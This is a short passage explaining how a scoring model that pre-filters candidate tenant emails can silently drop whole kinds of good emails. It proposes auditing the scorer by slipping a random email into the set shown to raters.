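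The scorer can also remove whole groups of good emails. If it undervalues short emails, it may remove every one, and if it was trained mostly on bold tenants' ratings, it may leave nothing that a fearful tenant would send. Raters wouldn't notice, because they don't see the removed emails. To check for this, the service can give one of the four places to a random email from the other 60. Most of these will lose, but if raters prefer them more often than the scorer predicts, the scorer is removing good emails.
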